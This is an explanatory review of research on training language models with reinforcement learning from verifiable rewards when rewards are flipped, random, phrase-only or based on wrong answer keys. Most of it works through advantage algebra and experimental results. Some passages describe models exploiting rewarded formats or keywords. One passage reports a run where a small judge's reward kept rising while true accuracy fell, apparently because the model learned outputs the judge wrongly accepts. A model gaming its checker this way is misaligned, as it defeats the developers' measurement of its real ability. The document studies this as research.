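# Training language models to reason with flipped, random or phrase-only rewards

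## What is rewarded in reasoning training, and how can the reward be corrupted?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the final answer of each response from a language model, and the result is the reward. Developers use RLVR mostly in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare an answer with a key or run code against tests. They first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, from which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). RLVR comes late in training and changes the model's parameters to make responses that pass the check more likely.

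*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training an open family of models, gave the method its name. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, scores responses with a reward model, a second neural network that imitates human judgements. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a verification function and kept the existing training objective. Such a check costs little and needs no human annotators. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, adds that researchers have widely assumed such checks are hard to game.

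Since 2025, several groups have deliberately corrupted this reward. They flipped up to 40% of the rewards, assigned them at random, or gave them for stock phrases such as "first, I need to" regardless of the answer. In many of these runs, scores on mathematics tests still rose. Interpreting these results requires knowing what a reward does in a single training step.

### One training step

A training step starts from a question in a training set. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The model writes several complete responses to the question, called rollouts. They differ because the model draws each token at random from a probability distribution. Experiments covered here use 4 to 64 rollouts per question.

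The prompt usually asks the model to put its final answer in a box, a typesetting command that sets the answer apart from the working. A short program, called the checker or verifier, converts the content of the box to a standard form (fractions to decimals, for instance) and compares it with the answer key. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. This is called an outcome reward because the steps before the box do not affect it.

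Suppose that the model produces four rollouts to the sum above, whose correct answer is 79.637:

- A works through the two operations and boxes 79.637.
- B does the same, slips in one digit and boxes 79.737.
- C writes a few lines of Python, guesses the output without running them, and boxes −33.054.
- D reasons at great length and hits the length limit before it boxes anything.

The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The training algorithm does not use them as they stand. It first converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better the rollout did than some baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes the baseline from the group of rollouts to the same question:

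Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁ … r_G)) / std(r₁ … r_G)

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, G is the number of rollouts in the group, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. In the example the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Rollout A gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and B, C and D each get (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. *OR Else* (2026) points out that some implementations compute the standard deviation slightly differently. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by three instead of four would give advantages of 1.5 and −0.5, with the same signs. Implementations also add a tiny constant to the denominator so that it is never zero.

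The update then changes the parameters to make rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and rollouts with a negative advantage less likely. To keep each step small, GRPO clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability to a narrow band around 1. Under an outcome reward, every token in a rollout has the same advantage. Every token of A therefore gets 1.73, including the opening phrase and the layout as well as the arithmetic. Every token of B gets −0.58, including the correct first subtraction.

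The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to groups in which almost all rollouts get the same reward. With two correct rollouts out of four, the correct ones get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. With one correct rollout out of sixteen, that rollout gets 3.87. If all sixteen are wrong but the checker mistakenly accepts one, that rollout also gets 3.87.

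Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all have the same reward. Each reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero, and so is the gradient (the direction and size of the parameter change). *DAPO* (2025), which describes a GRPO variant, recommends discarding such groups and sampling replacements.

The other algorithm in these experiments is proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). It takes its baseline from a critic, a second network that learns to predict how much reward a response will earn. The critic's prediction seldom equals the reward exactly, so PPO can still change the model when four rewards are identical.

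### Seven corrupted rewards

The experiments replace the correct reward of 1 or 0 with the seven corrupted rewards below, ordered roughly from those that still depend on the true answer to one that favors wrong answers.

1. Random flips. The checker uses the true key, and a random draw then reverses some of the results: with probability p, the flip rate, a 1 becomes a 0 and a 0 becomes a 1. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reversed all rollouts to a question together, a question-wise flip. A response-wise flip draws separately for each rollout.
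2. Wrong answer keys. The checker works properly but compares the rollouts with a key that is itself wrong. In one of their set-ups Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used a random whole number between 1 and 1000 as the key. Wrong keys also turn up in ordinary data. The same two researchers corrected 372 of 600 items that they had sampled from BIRD, a collection of questions for translation into database queries.
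3. A majority vote as the key. The model answers each training question 64 times before training starts, and its most frequent answer becomes the key. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, included this as a weak but still informative reward.
4. A format-only reward. Any rollout with something in the box gets a 1, whatever the something is.
5. A phrase-only reward. Lv and colleagues gave 0.025 for each appearance of a phrase from a fixed list, up to a total of 1, and did not check the answer. They named this the reasoning pattern reward.
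6. A coin toss. Each rollout gets a 1 with a fixed probability, which was one half in the main runs of Shao and colleagues.
7. A reward for wrong answers. Shao and colleagues kept only the questions on which the majority vote had been wrong and rewarded the rollouts that agreed with it. Random numbers almost never match what a model writes, whereas these keys are mistakes to which the model is prone, so rollouts match them often.

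The table shows each rule applied to rollouts A to D. The random draws, majority answers and phrase counts are invented for illustration.

| Reward | A (79.637) | B (79.737) | C (−33.054) | D (no answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer key | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random flip of the whole question | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong key (the random number 412) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority vote, where most earlier answers were 79.637 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
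| Format only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Phrase only (2, 1, 0 and 8 phrases) | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Coin toss | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong answers, where most earlier answers were 79.737 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The question-wise flip reverses the sign of every advantage, so the only correct rollout gets −1.73 and the three failures get 0.58 each. The random key has no effect on this group, since all four rewards are equal. Under the format-only reward, A, B and C each get 0.58 and D gets −1.73, so the strongest push is against leaving the box empty. The phrase-only reward is highest for D, the one rollout without an answer. The coin toss favours two wrong rollouts here, but over many groups it favours correct and wrong ones in proportion to how often each occurs.

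### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a reward of 1 for a wrong response, such as the 1 B gets for its format. A false negative is a reward of 0 for a correct response, such as the 0 A gets from the coin. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses that get a 1, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct responses that get a 0. Randomly flipping rewards with probability p makes both rates p. A fair coin toss makes both rates 50%, so it is equivalent to flipping each response's reward with probability 50%. A reward for matching a wrong answer key has a false-negative rate of 100%, because no correct response can match the key.

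Even when no one deliberately corrupts the reward, checkers sometimes reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. A checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct, and most of these had been rejected because of language, formatting or notation. Their survey also gives error rates on MATH-500, a common mathematics test. A rule-based program had 10.4% false negatives (correct answers rejected) and no false positives (wrong answers accepted), while a language model used as a judge had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives.

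How the errors arise matters as well as how often they occur. Egashira and colleagues call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic if it depends on the question or on features of the response, such as a keyword. A model cannot learn to provoke random errors, and the false-positive and false-negative rates stay constant through training. It can learn to write a rewarded keyword, and the false-positive rate then rises during training. Flips and coin tosses produce random errors. Format-only and phrase-only rewards produce systematic errors that are easy to exploit. A wrong answer key also produces systematic errors, because they depend on the question, but a model can collect the reward only by giving the particular wrong answer in the key.

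### Models, tests and scores

Researchers start RLVR from either a base model or an instruction-tuned model. A base model has only been pretrained, so it continues text and may not answer a question in the expected form or stop after the answer. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on examples of requests and good replies. Llama-3.1-8B is a base model and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is its instruction-tuned version, where "8B" means eight billion parameters. Three model families recur in the experiments: Qwen from Alibaba, Llama from Meta, and OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data. Qwen2.5-Math is a version of Qwen2.5 specialised for mathematics, and much of the argument depends on results from it.

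Nearly all the experiments test models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems with answers that a program can check. Many also report results on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a harder contest for high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. The AIME has two fifteen-question exams a year, so each question is worth 3.3 percentage points of a model's score for that year, compared with 0.2 points on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues describe their AIME results as noisy. Lv and colleagues saw larger fluctuations on AIME than on MATH-500, which they attribute to the difficulty of the questions. The 2025 AIME questions were not yet public when the Qwen2.5 models came out, so those models cannot have seen them in pretraining.

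Pass@1 is the share of questions that a model solves in a single attempt, and pass@k is the share that it solves in at least one of k attempts. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a question in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in sixteen independent attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. If it can never solve the question, its chance stays at zero for any k. Training that only makes a model more consistent will raise pass@1 a great deal but leave pass@k about the same when k is large. Comparing the two is therefore one way to distinguish elicitation, in which training makes a model use an ability it already had, from teaching a new ability.

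### The puzzle

Models can improve on MATH-500 even when their rewards contain errors or carry no information. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with 40% of rewards flipped, and its score peaked at 72%, compared with 76% with clean rewards and 70% with the phrase-only reward. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for rewards based on correct answers. The model's score rose under every reward they tried, including one for wrong answers.

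The pattern has exceptions. Zhu and Kang trained a model with random numbers as answer keys, and it ended up worse than before training. Rewards that worked on Qwen often did nothing for Llama and OLMo, or lowered their scores. But model family doesn't fully explain the difference, since *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports large gains from coin-toss rewards on a variant of OLMo-2. Because a fair coin carries no information about mathematics, those gains must have come from what the model had learned in pretraining, how the algorithm handles random rewards, or how the researchers measured the scores before and after training.

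## Why does training still work when 40% of the rewards are flipped?

Simple algebra explains most of how random flips affect training. The main experiment on random flips is the first of four that Lv and colleagues published in May 2025.

### Training Qwen2.5-7B on flipped rewards

Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 mathematics problems of varying difficulty. Each step used a batch of 128 questions, with four rollouts per question and at most 4,096 tokens per rollout. They trained only the critic for the first 20 steps, so that its predictions would be usable before the language model began to change. They repeated the training with question-wise flip rates of 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50%. All tests used correct scoring.

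The model started at about 5% on MATH-500 and peaked at 75.85% with clean rewards and 72.02% with 40% of rewards flipped. At lower flip rates, scores rose about as fast as in the clean run and ended close to it. At 50%, training failed. Lv and colleagues show only the first 150 steps because the scores had levelled off by then.

The gap between 75.85% and 72.02% is 19 questions out of 500. Both figures are peaks of fluctuating curves, and Lv and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the exact effect of the flips is uncertain. The rise from 5% to more than 70% is much too large to be a fluctuation, but the low starting score may partly reflect answers that the checker could not parse.

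The pattern was similar on two harder tests, AIME 2024 and GPQA (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions). The model trained with 20% of rewards flipped reached a higher peak score than the one trained with clean rewards, but scores on these tests fluctuated too much for this to show that noise helps.

The same experiment on two other models gave mixed results. Qwen2.5-3B also ended near its clean-reward score at flip rates up to 40%, but it learned noticeably more slowly than the 7B model. Llama-3.1-8B did much worse than the Qwen models even with clean rewards, and its scores fell as the flip rate rose, with MATH-500 accuracy dropping to zero at 30%.

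### The average effect of a flip

Let r be the true reward of a response, 1 or 0, and let p be the flip rate. With probability 1 − p the response keeps its reward r, and with probability p it gets 1 − r instead. Its average reward is therefore

E[r′] = (1 − p)·r + p·(1 − r) = p + (1 − 2p)·r

A wrong response (r = 0) gets an average reward of p, and a correct one (r = 1) gets 1 − p, a difference of 1 − 2p.

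| Flip rate p | Average reward if correct | Average reward if wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

Correct responses still get a higher reward on average than wrong ones at every flip rate below 50%. The constant p in the formula doesn't affect learning, because every response gets it and the baseline subtracts it. Learning depends only on the difference between the average rewards for correct and wrong responses.

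The same reasoning works when the two kinds of error have different rates. A wrong response gets a reward of 1 as often as the false-positive rate, and a correct response gets it as often as one minus the false-negative rate. The difference is the signal factor:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

Statisticians call J Youden's index. A perfect checker has J = 1, a coin toss has J = 0, and a checker that rewards wrong answers more often than right ones has a negative J. If each reward is flipped at random with probability p, J = 1 − 2p, so a 40% flip rate gives J = 0.2, a fifth of the signal from a perfect checker.

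Of the four rollouts for the sum 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, A is correct and B, C and D are wrong. In PPO with clean rewards, a well-trained critic predicts the average reward, 0.25, so A's advantage is 0.75 and the others' is −0.25. With 40% of the rewards flipped, the average reward is 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.45, and the critic learns to predict that instead.

| | A (correct) | B, C and D (wrong) |
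|---|---|---|
| Clean rewards | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 40% flips, this question not flipped (6 times in 10) | 0.55 | −0.45 |
| 40% flips, this question flipped (4 times in 10) | −0.45 | 0.55 |
| Average with 40% flips | 0.15 | −0.05 |

The average advantages are exactly a fifth of the clean ones. On a flipped question, the update pushes the wrong way, against A and toward B, C and D, but on average it still pushes toward A.

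In GRPO, question-wise flips scale the average advantage by the same factor. Such a flip only reverses the sign of an advantage A, so the average is (1 − p)·A + p·(−A) = (1 − 2p)·A, as Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye show in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026). At 40% flips, the advantage of rollout A averages 0.35 instead of 1.73, and those of the other three average −0.12 instead of −0.58. Plesner and colleagues add that clipping in PPO and GRPO makes the real update deviate somewhat from this proportion.

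### Averaging over questions

Averaging helps only if the model sees enough cases for the errors to cancel. In 150 steps with 128 questions each, the model sees at most 19,200 questions, about a third of the 57,000 available. Unless the sampling drew some questions twice, the model never saw the same question with flipped rewards one time and correct rewards another, so the errors could not have cancelled that way.

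The errors cancel across questions. An update on one question changes parameters that the model uses for all of them, and correct responses to different questions have much in common. They reach an answer before the length limit, put it in the box, and work through calculations instead of guessing the results. When one of these habits is more common in correct rollouts than in wrong ones, training on an unflipped question strengthens it and training on a flipped question weakens it.

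At a flip rate of 40%, a batch of 128 questions contains on average 77 with unflipped rewards and 51 with flipped ones. If every question had equal influence, only about one batch in a hundred would push the language model the wrong way. Over the 130 steps that changed the model, about 10,000 questions pushed it the right way and 6,700 the wrong way. At a flip rate of 50%, the two groups are equal in size, so the rewards give no net signal to learn from.

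### Does this require good reasoning in wrong answers?

Lv and colleagues drew a different conclusion. Because the model improved even though many wrong responses got a reward of 1, they inferred that these responses must contain valuable reasoning despite their wrong final answers. Otherwise, they argued, so many mistaken rewards would have hurt performance or at least slowed learning. From this they hypothesised that reinforcement learning works mainly by finding reasoning patterns that let the model use what it learned in pretraining.

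The model would learn to prefer A even if B, C and D were strings of random characters, because the table of advantages would be exactly the same. At a 40% flip rate, wrong responses still get rewards, but less often than correct ones, so training makes them rarer regardless of their quality.

Some wrong responses do contain good reasoning. Rollout B, for example, is correct except for one digit. But the experiment can't show that this reasoning matters, because the outcome would be much the same if it didn't.

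The failure at 50% also counts against the inference. Raising the flip rate from 40% to 50% raises the chance that a wrong response gets a reward only from 0.4 to 0.5. If good reasoning in those responses kept training going, training should have worked about as well at 50%. Instead, learning stopped at that rate, where J is zero.

Lv and colleagues' point about speed is harder to dismiss, because learning should be slower with a fifth of the signal. Qwen2.5-3B was noticeably slower with 40% of the rewards flipped, but they describe the 7B model's convergence at that rate as rapid. The algebra alone does not explain this. Most of the rise from 5% may have come from something easy to learn, such as giving a final answer in the expected form, so that even a weak signal was enough within 150 steps.

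### Rewards above, at and below J = 0

If J is what matters, training should improve a model when J is positive, do nothing when J is zero, and make the model worse when J is negative. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived this prediction for GRPO and tested it in *Rate or Fate?*.

In their analysis, each question has a share w of wrong responses, which training changes over time. The average advantage of a correct response exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. For the four rollouts with clean rewards, w is 0.75 and σ is 0.433, so the gap is 1 / 0.433 = 2.31. This matches the difference between 1.73 and −0.58. From this gap Rad and colleagues obtain the speed at which w changes:

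dw/dt = −η · (J/σ) · [w(1 − w)]²

Here η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive when w is strictly between 0 and 1, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. The last factor is largest when the model solves a question about half the time. It is zero when w is 1, so a question that the model never solves stays unsolved. The derivation assumes small update steps and reward errors that depend only on whether the response is correct.

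The equation also implies that training with any positive J eventually eliminates the wrong responses, and that noise only slows this down. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with clean rewards.

To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python programming problems, sampling eight rollouts per problem and checking each against a set of tests. They flipped the results of individual responses, with separate rates for false positives and false negatives. They ran each condition five times, with 1,410 steps per run. The table gives the average pass@1 on 594 other problems. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of these.

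| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Pass@1 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The results follow the order the theory predicts. With J = 0 the model hardly changed, and with J slightly below zero it lost almost all its ability to solve the problems. The scores still differed when the runs ended, so the results do not show that noisy training eventually catches up, and Rad and colleagues leave that question open.

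The collapse at J = −0.1 is much larger than any gain at a positive J. Rad and colleagues suspect that this is a side effect of the length limit. A deteriorating model may write longer responses, and their software gives a reward of 0 to any response that the limit cuts off. This adds false negatives and lowers J further.

Lv and colleagues describe the run with 50% flips as a collapse, but Gupta and Joshi interpret it as the failure to learn that the theory predicts for J = 0. Collapse and failure to learn are hard to tell apart in a model that starts at 5%.

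### False positives and false negatives at the same J

Of the two runs with J = 0.3, the one with only false positives ended 1.4 points lower. For intuition, suppose that 13 of 100 responses are correct. With a false-negative rate of 70% and no false positives, about 4 responses get a reward, all of them correct. With a false-positive rate of 70% and no false negatives, 74 responses get a reward and only 13 of them are correct, so the correct ones hardly stand out.

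The term J/σ captures this. With a 13% success rate, σ is about 0.19 when all the errors are false negatives and about 0.44 when they are all false positives, so the signal is stronger with false negatives. Groups of only eight rollouts reduce this advantage, because with false negatives most groups would contain no reward.

Rad and colleagues also connect the result to their formulas for late training, but those formulas predict the opposite, that wrong responses disappear faster when there are no false negatives. According to J/σ, false positives do more damage while the model gets a question wrong more than half the time, and false negatives do more damage after that. The model's accuracy never exceeded 21% in this experiment, so it was nearly always in the range where false positives do more damage.

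### Flipping a question or flipping a response

Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for whole questions because they thought that flipping them for single responses would be too mild a test. They argued that when a model gives several correct responses and only some are rewarded, the rewards become sparser, which may slow learning but barely affects the final score. They gave no experiment to support this.

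Plesner and colleagues compared the two and found the opposite. They trained Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B with GRPO on 374 basic Python problems. Each problem has three tests, and the reward is the share the program passes. They flipped 10% of the results in different ways during training and measured the share of tests passed on 90 other problems, which were checked correctly. The table gives each run's best score.

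| What each flip covers (10% flips) | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 90.0 | 90.5 |
| All rollouts to a question | 89.1 | 90.0 |
| One whole response | 86.4 | 86.6 |
| One test result of one response | 85.4 | 87.5 |

Question-wise flips lowered accuracy by less than one point, while response-wise flips at the same rate lowered it by 3.0 to 4.6 points. This evidence is limited, because most response-wise conditions had only one or two runs and the larger loss amounts to about three or four of the 90 test problems. But the direction was the same for both models.

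All these flips have the same average reward, so J cannot explain the difference. It comes from groups of rollouts with identical rewards, which do not change the model under GRPO. If the model gives eight correct responses to a question, a question-wise flip turns all eight rewards from 1 to 0. The rewards are still identical, so the flip has no effect.

Response-wise flips can make the rewards within these groups differ. With eight correct responses and a 10% flip rate, the chance that at least one reward flips is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. If exactly one flips, that response gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get 0.38 each, so GRPO pushes hard against a correct response. Similarly, a single false positive in a group of eight wrong responses gets an advantage of 2.65. These pushes cancel on average, because each of the eight responses is equally likely to be flipped, but they add noise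 to the update.

Response-wise flips also weaken the signal in the remaining groups, because the extra variation raises σ. If the model gets a question right nine times in ten, the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong responses in a large group is 3.33 with clean rewards, 2.67 with 10% question-wise flips and 2.08 with 10% response-wise flips. The difference between the two kinds of flip matters most when a model gets most questions right, as Qwen3 8B did by the end of training.

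Under PPO, a group of responses that all get the same reward can still change the model, which may explain why Lv and colleagues expected the reverse. Suppose the model answers a question correctly all four times and the critic predicts 0.9. A question-wise flip gives all four correct responses an advantage of −0.9. Response-wise flips would usually affect only one of the four, and the other three would partly offset it. Question-wise flips are therefore noisier under PPO, while response-wise flips are noisier under GRPO. Neither team tested both algorithms, so this explanation is based only on the algebra.

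Plesner and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B with increasing rates of question-wise flips. The average of two late evaluations stayed within one point of the clean result, 89.0, at flip rates up to 20%. It was 1.4 points lower at 25% and 2.0 points lower at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, since the 95% confidence interval at 20% flips runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At flip rates of 40% and above, the average dropped substantially.

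With 40% of the rewards flipped, the best pass@1 was 75.6%, compared with 81.4% for the clean run. Pass@16 was the same in both, so the model had mainly become less consistent.

Plesner and colleagues' set-up differs from that of Lv and colleagues in an important way. They had only 374 training problems, so the model saw each one many times, and they redrew the flips each time. If the reward for a problem was flipped once, it would usually be correct the next time. Their experiments do not cover a checker that always makes the same mistake on the same problem, which would never give the model that correction.

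### Reward models that are sometimes wrong

In their third experiment, Lv and colleagues replaced the artificial random flips with real errors made by reward models. They used HelpSteer3, an Nvidia dataset of 40,500 open-ended requests, each with two responses that human annotators had rated for helpfulness. They trained a reward model on these ratings and kept versions with accuracies of 65%, 75% and 85%. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps with each version as the only source of reward. The reward model scored only the final response, not the reasoning before it.

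OpenAI's language model GPT-4o compared the trained models' responses to 200 requests, judging each pair in both orders. The model trained with the 85% reward model beat the one trained with the 75% reward model by a net 4% (wins minus losses) and the one trained with the 65% reward model by a net 25%. Three graduate students who judged the responses reached similar overall results.

If a reward model made both kinds of error equally often, accuracies of 85%, 75% and 65% would correspond to J = 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Qwen2.5-7B had learned mathematics well with J = 0.2, so J alone does not explain why the loss at 65% was so large. Lv and colleagues point to the reward model's scores, which are graded instead of 1 or 0. The less accurate versions gave scores close to 0.5 even when they were right, and the variance of the scores fell from 0.194 at 85% accuracy to 0.116 at 75% and 0.067 at 65%. Good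 and bad responses therefore got more similar rewards than expected from the accuracy alone. Lv and colleagues could not separate this effect from that of accuracy.

Another difference is that a reward model's errors are not random. Plesner and colleagues replaced the program that runs the tests with a judge, a language model that predicts whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 87.1, close to the clean run's 90.0. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4 early in training, then declined to 65.2. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct results, but the smaller one also accepted many wrong ones.

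The smaller judge's rewards kept rising while the true score fell. One would expect this pattern if the model learned to write programs that the judge wrongly accepts, whereas random flips do not produce it. Plesner and colleagues did not confirm this explanation, and they ran each judge only once.

### What J does not predict

Llama-3.1-8B is the clearest exception. At a flip rate of 30%, J is 0.4, twice the value at which Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72%. A lower J should slow learning, but Llama's score on MATH-500 fell to zero. Lv and colleagues attribute this to Llama's weaker reasoning ability.

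This explanation has a plausible mechanism. J only multiplies the clean signal, so if that signal is small, what survives the flips is smaller still. If a model solves 5% of its training questions on each attempt, all four rollouts are wrong for 81% of questions, and PPO learns almost nothing useful from them. If the rewards are flipped on 30% of those questions, PPO pushes the model strongly toward whatever its wrong responses happened to contain. These pushes cancel on average, but with so little signal to oppose them, they could move the model to a state where it no longer gives readable answers. In the equation of Rad and colleagues, a model that never answers correctly cannot recover. No one has tested whether this happened to Llama.

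Tolerance for noisy rewards seems to depend more generally on the match between model and task. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) compares two model families on several kinds of task and finds that models tolerated noisy rewards well on tasks they could already partly do and poorly on the others. This was true even on tasks that could not have been in the pretraining data, so the tolerance did not depend on having seen the test questions. Correct rewards still gave the largest improvements in every case.

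The same kind of noise can lower scores by very different amounts. El Mansouri and colleagues, in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), flipped rewards response by response, with separate rates for the two kinds of error. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, scores fell by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending strongly on the model. Some of the drop may come from the training set-up, which left out the clipping that normally limits each step. Restoring it in a short test raised the score under noise by about 6 points. The set-up also penalized moving away from the original model. Rad and colleagues show that such a penalty makes training settle at a point that depends on J, so a noisy run would not catch up with a clean one even with unlimited time.

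Some models also improve when J is zero, as Qwen2.5-Math-7B did with coin-toss rewards, although the theory predicts no systematic change.

Finally, J describes the effect of errors only if the chance of an error depends solely on whether the response is correct, which is not the case when the answer key is wrong. Methods that correct the update for known error rates rely on the same assumption, including those proposed in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

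## Do wrong answer keys do more harm than random flips, and can the damage be corrected?

Random flips do limited damage because the errors cancel on average. The errors from a wrong answer key may not cancel, because the key rewards the same wrong answer every time the question comes up. The table compares GRPO's advantages for the sum 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 under the correct key, a flip of the whole question, and two wrong keys. The first wrong key, 79.737, is the answer rollout B reached by getting one digit wrong, and the second, 412, is a random number.

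| | A (correct) | B (79.737) | C (−33.054) | D (no answer) | J on this question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct key | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 1 |
| Whole question flipped | −1.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | −1 |
| Key 79.737 | −0.58 | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −1/3 |
| Key 412 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On a single visit to the question, the flip does more harm than the wrong key. It pushes three times as hard against A and rewards even the guess in C and the unfinished answer in D. The key 79.737 still pushes against C and D, so the model still learns to finish its work and fill the box. If half the questions in a training set had such a key, the average J would be (1 − 1/3)/2 = 0.33. Flipping half the questions would bring it to 0.

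The comparison between wrong keys and random flips can change when training visits the same question many times. If the software redraws the flips on each visit, a correct rollout that missed its reward usually gets it on the next visit, but under a wrong key it never does. The errors from wrong keys could still cancel across questions, but this is less likely when the keys share a cause, such as a kind of mistake the model makes repeatedly.

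The harm from a wrong key also depends on whether the model ever gives that answer. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong key active if the model can produce it and inactive if it can't. An inactive key such as 412 only wastes the rollouts, because they all get the same reward. An active key pushes the model toward the wrong answer.

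To compare inactive and active wrong keys, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics questions and replaced between 10% and 90% of the answer keys. Inactive keys were strings the model was unlikely to write, while active keys were wrong answers taken from its own current rollouts. Before training, the model averaged 24.8% on six mathematics tests. It averaged 36.2% after training with 90% inactive keys and 21.7% after training with 90% active keys.

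### Training on keys that are all wrong

Zhu and Kang tested wrong keys that are fixed in advance, as they are in real data. They started from the keys that Shao and colleagues had used to reward wrong answers, which were mistakes Qwen2.5-Math-7B had made on its training questions. They checked 20 of these supposedly wrong keys by hand and found that eight were correct. Some questions had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases the checker had failed to recognise the same answer in a different notation.

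They then filtered the whole set. OpenAI's model GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each question, a program compared the supposedly wrong key with that list, and GPT-5 judged the keys the program did not match. This removed 16.4% of the questions, or about 2,500, and left 12,769. A final manual check of 100 of GPT-5's decisions found no errors, which puts GPT-5's error rate below 3% with 95% confidence. The result from the first sample of 20 remains odd, because if 16.4% of the keys were actually correct, only about one in a hundred such samples would contain eight or more correct keys.

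Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the filtered keys, using 16 rollouts per question. The resulting model scored below the one trained on correct keys by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, an easier contest in the same series. Rewarding any boxed answer, whether or not it was correct, worked as well as training on the filtered keys or better.

They also mixed correct and wrong keys in different proportions. The average loss grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%, and they found no threshold below which wrong keys were harmless. With half the keys wrong, GRPO still came within several points of training on correct keys, whereas Lv and colleagues' model learned nothing when rewards were flipped on half the questions.

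Several measurements suggest that the model trained on wrong keys became more settled in its existing mistakes:

- Its average reward during training was about two and a half times as high as with correct keys, because it already tended to give the answers in the wrong keys.
- Its entropy, a measure of how varied its choices of the next token are, was 9% lower on average.
- Its answers to AIME questions averaged 932 tokens, against 1,343 for the model trained on correct keys.
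- Its pass@1 was higher than the untrained model's, but for larger k its pass@k was lower by up to 6.1 points. Training on correct keys raised pass@k throughout.

With wrong keys, the model got better at answering on the first attempt but lost some of the solutions it had previously found in several attempts. This last result matters most for telling whether training elicited existing ability or added new ability.

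Random whole numbers did more damage as answer keys than the model's own wrong answers did. The model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below its untrained score, even though Zhu and Kang stopped the run early. This is surprising because a random number should behave like an inactive key, but it can occasionally match a rollout's answer. If 16 rollouts contain four different whole numbers between 1 and 1000, the chance that one of them equals the key is 0.4%, so a batch of 64 questions contains a match about one time in four. A single matching rollout gets an advantage of 3.87, and no reward for correct answers counteracts it. Yang and colleagues used strings that hardly ever matched, and they always kept some correct keys. Either difference could explain why their model did not collapse.

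### What this changes about earlier claims

According to Zhu and Kang, Shao and colleagues trained the same model on answer keys that were meant to be all wrong and came within 5 points of correct keys on MATH-500. About one in six of those keys was in fact correct, so the run cannot count as training on purely wrong answers. With the correct keys filtered out, the gap is 9 points, though part of the change may come from differences in the two teams' training software and settings.

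The gain over the untrained model shrank to roughly what a format-only reward achieves. This fits the table of advantages, because a rollout has to reach an answer and put it in the box to match any key, even a wrong one.

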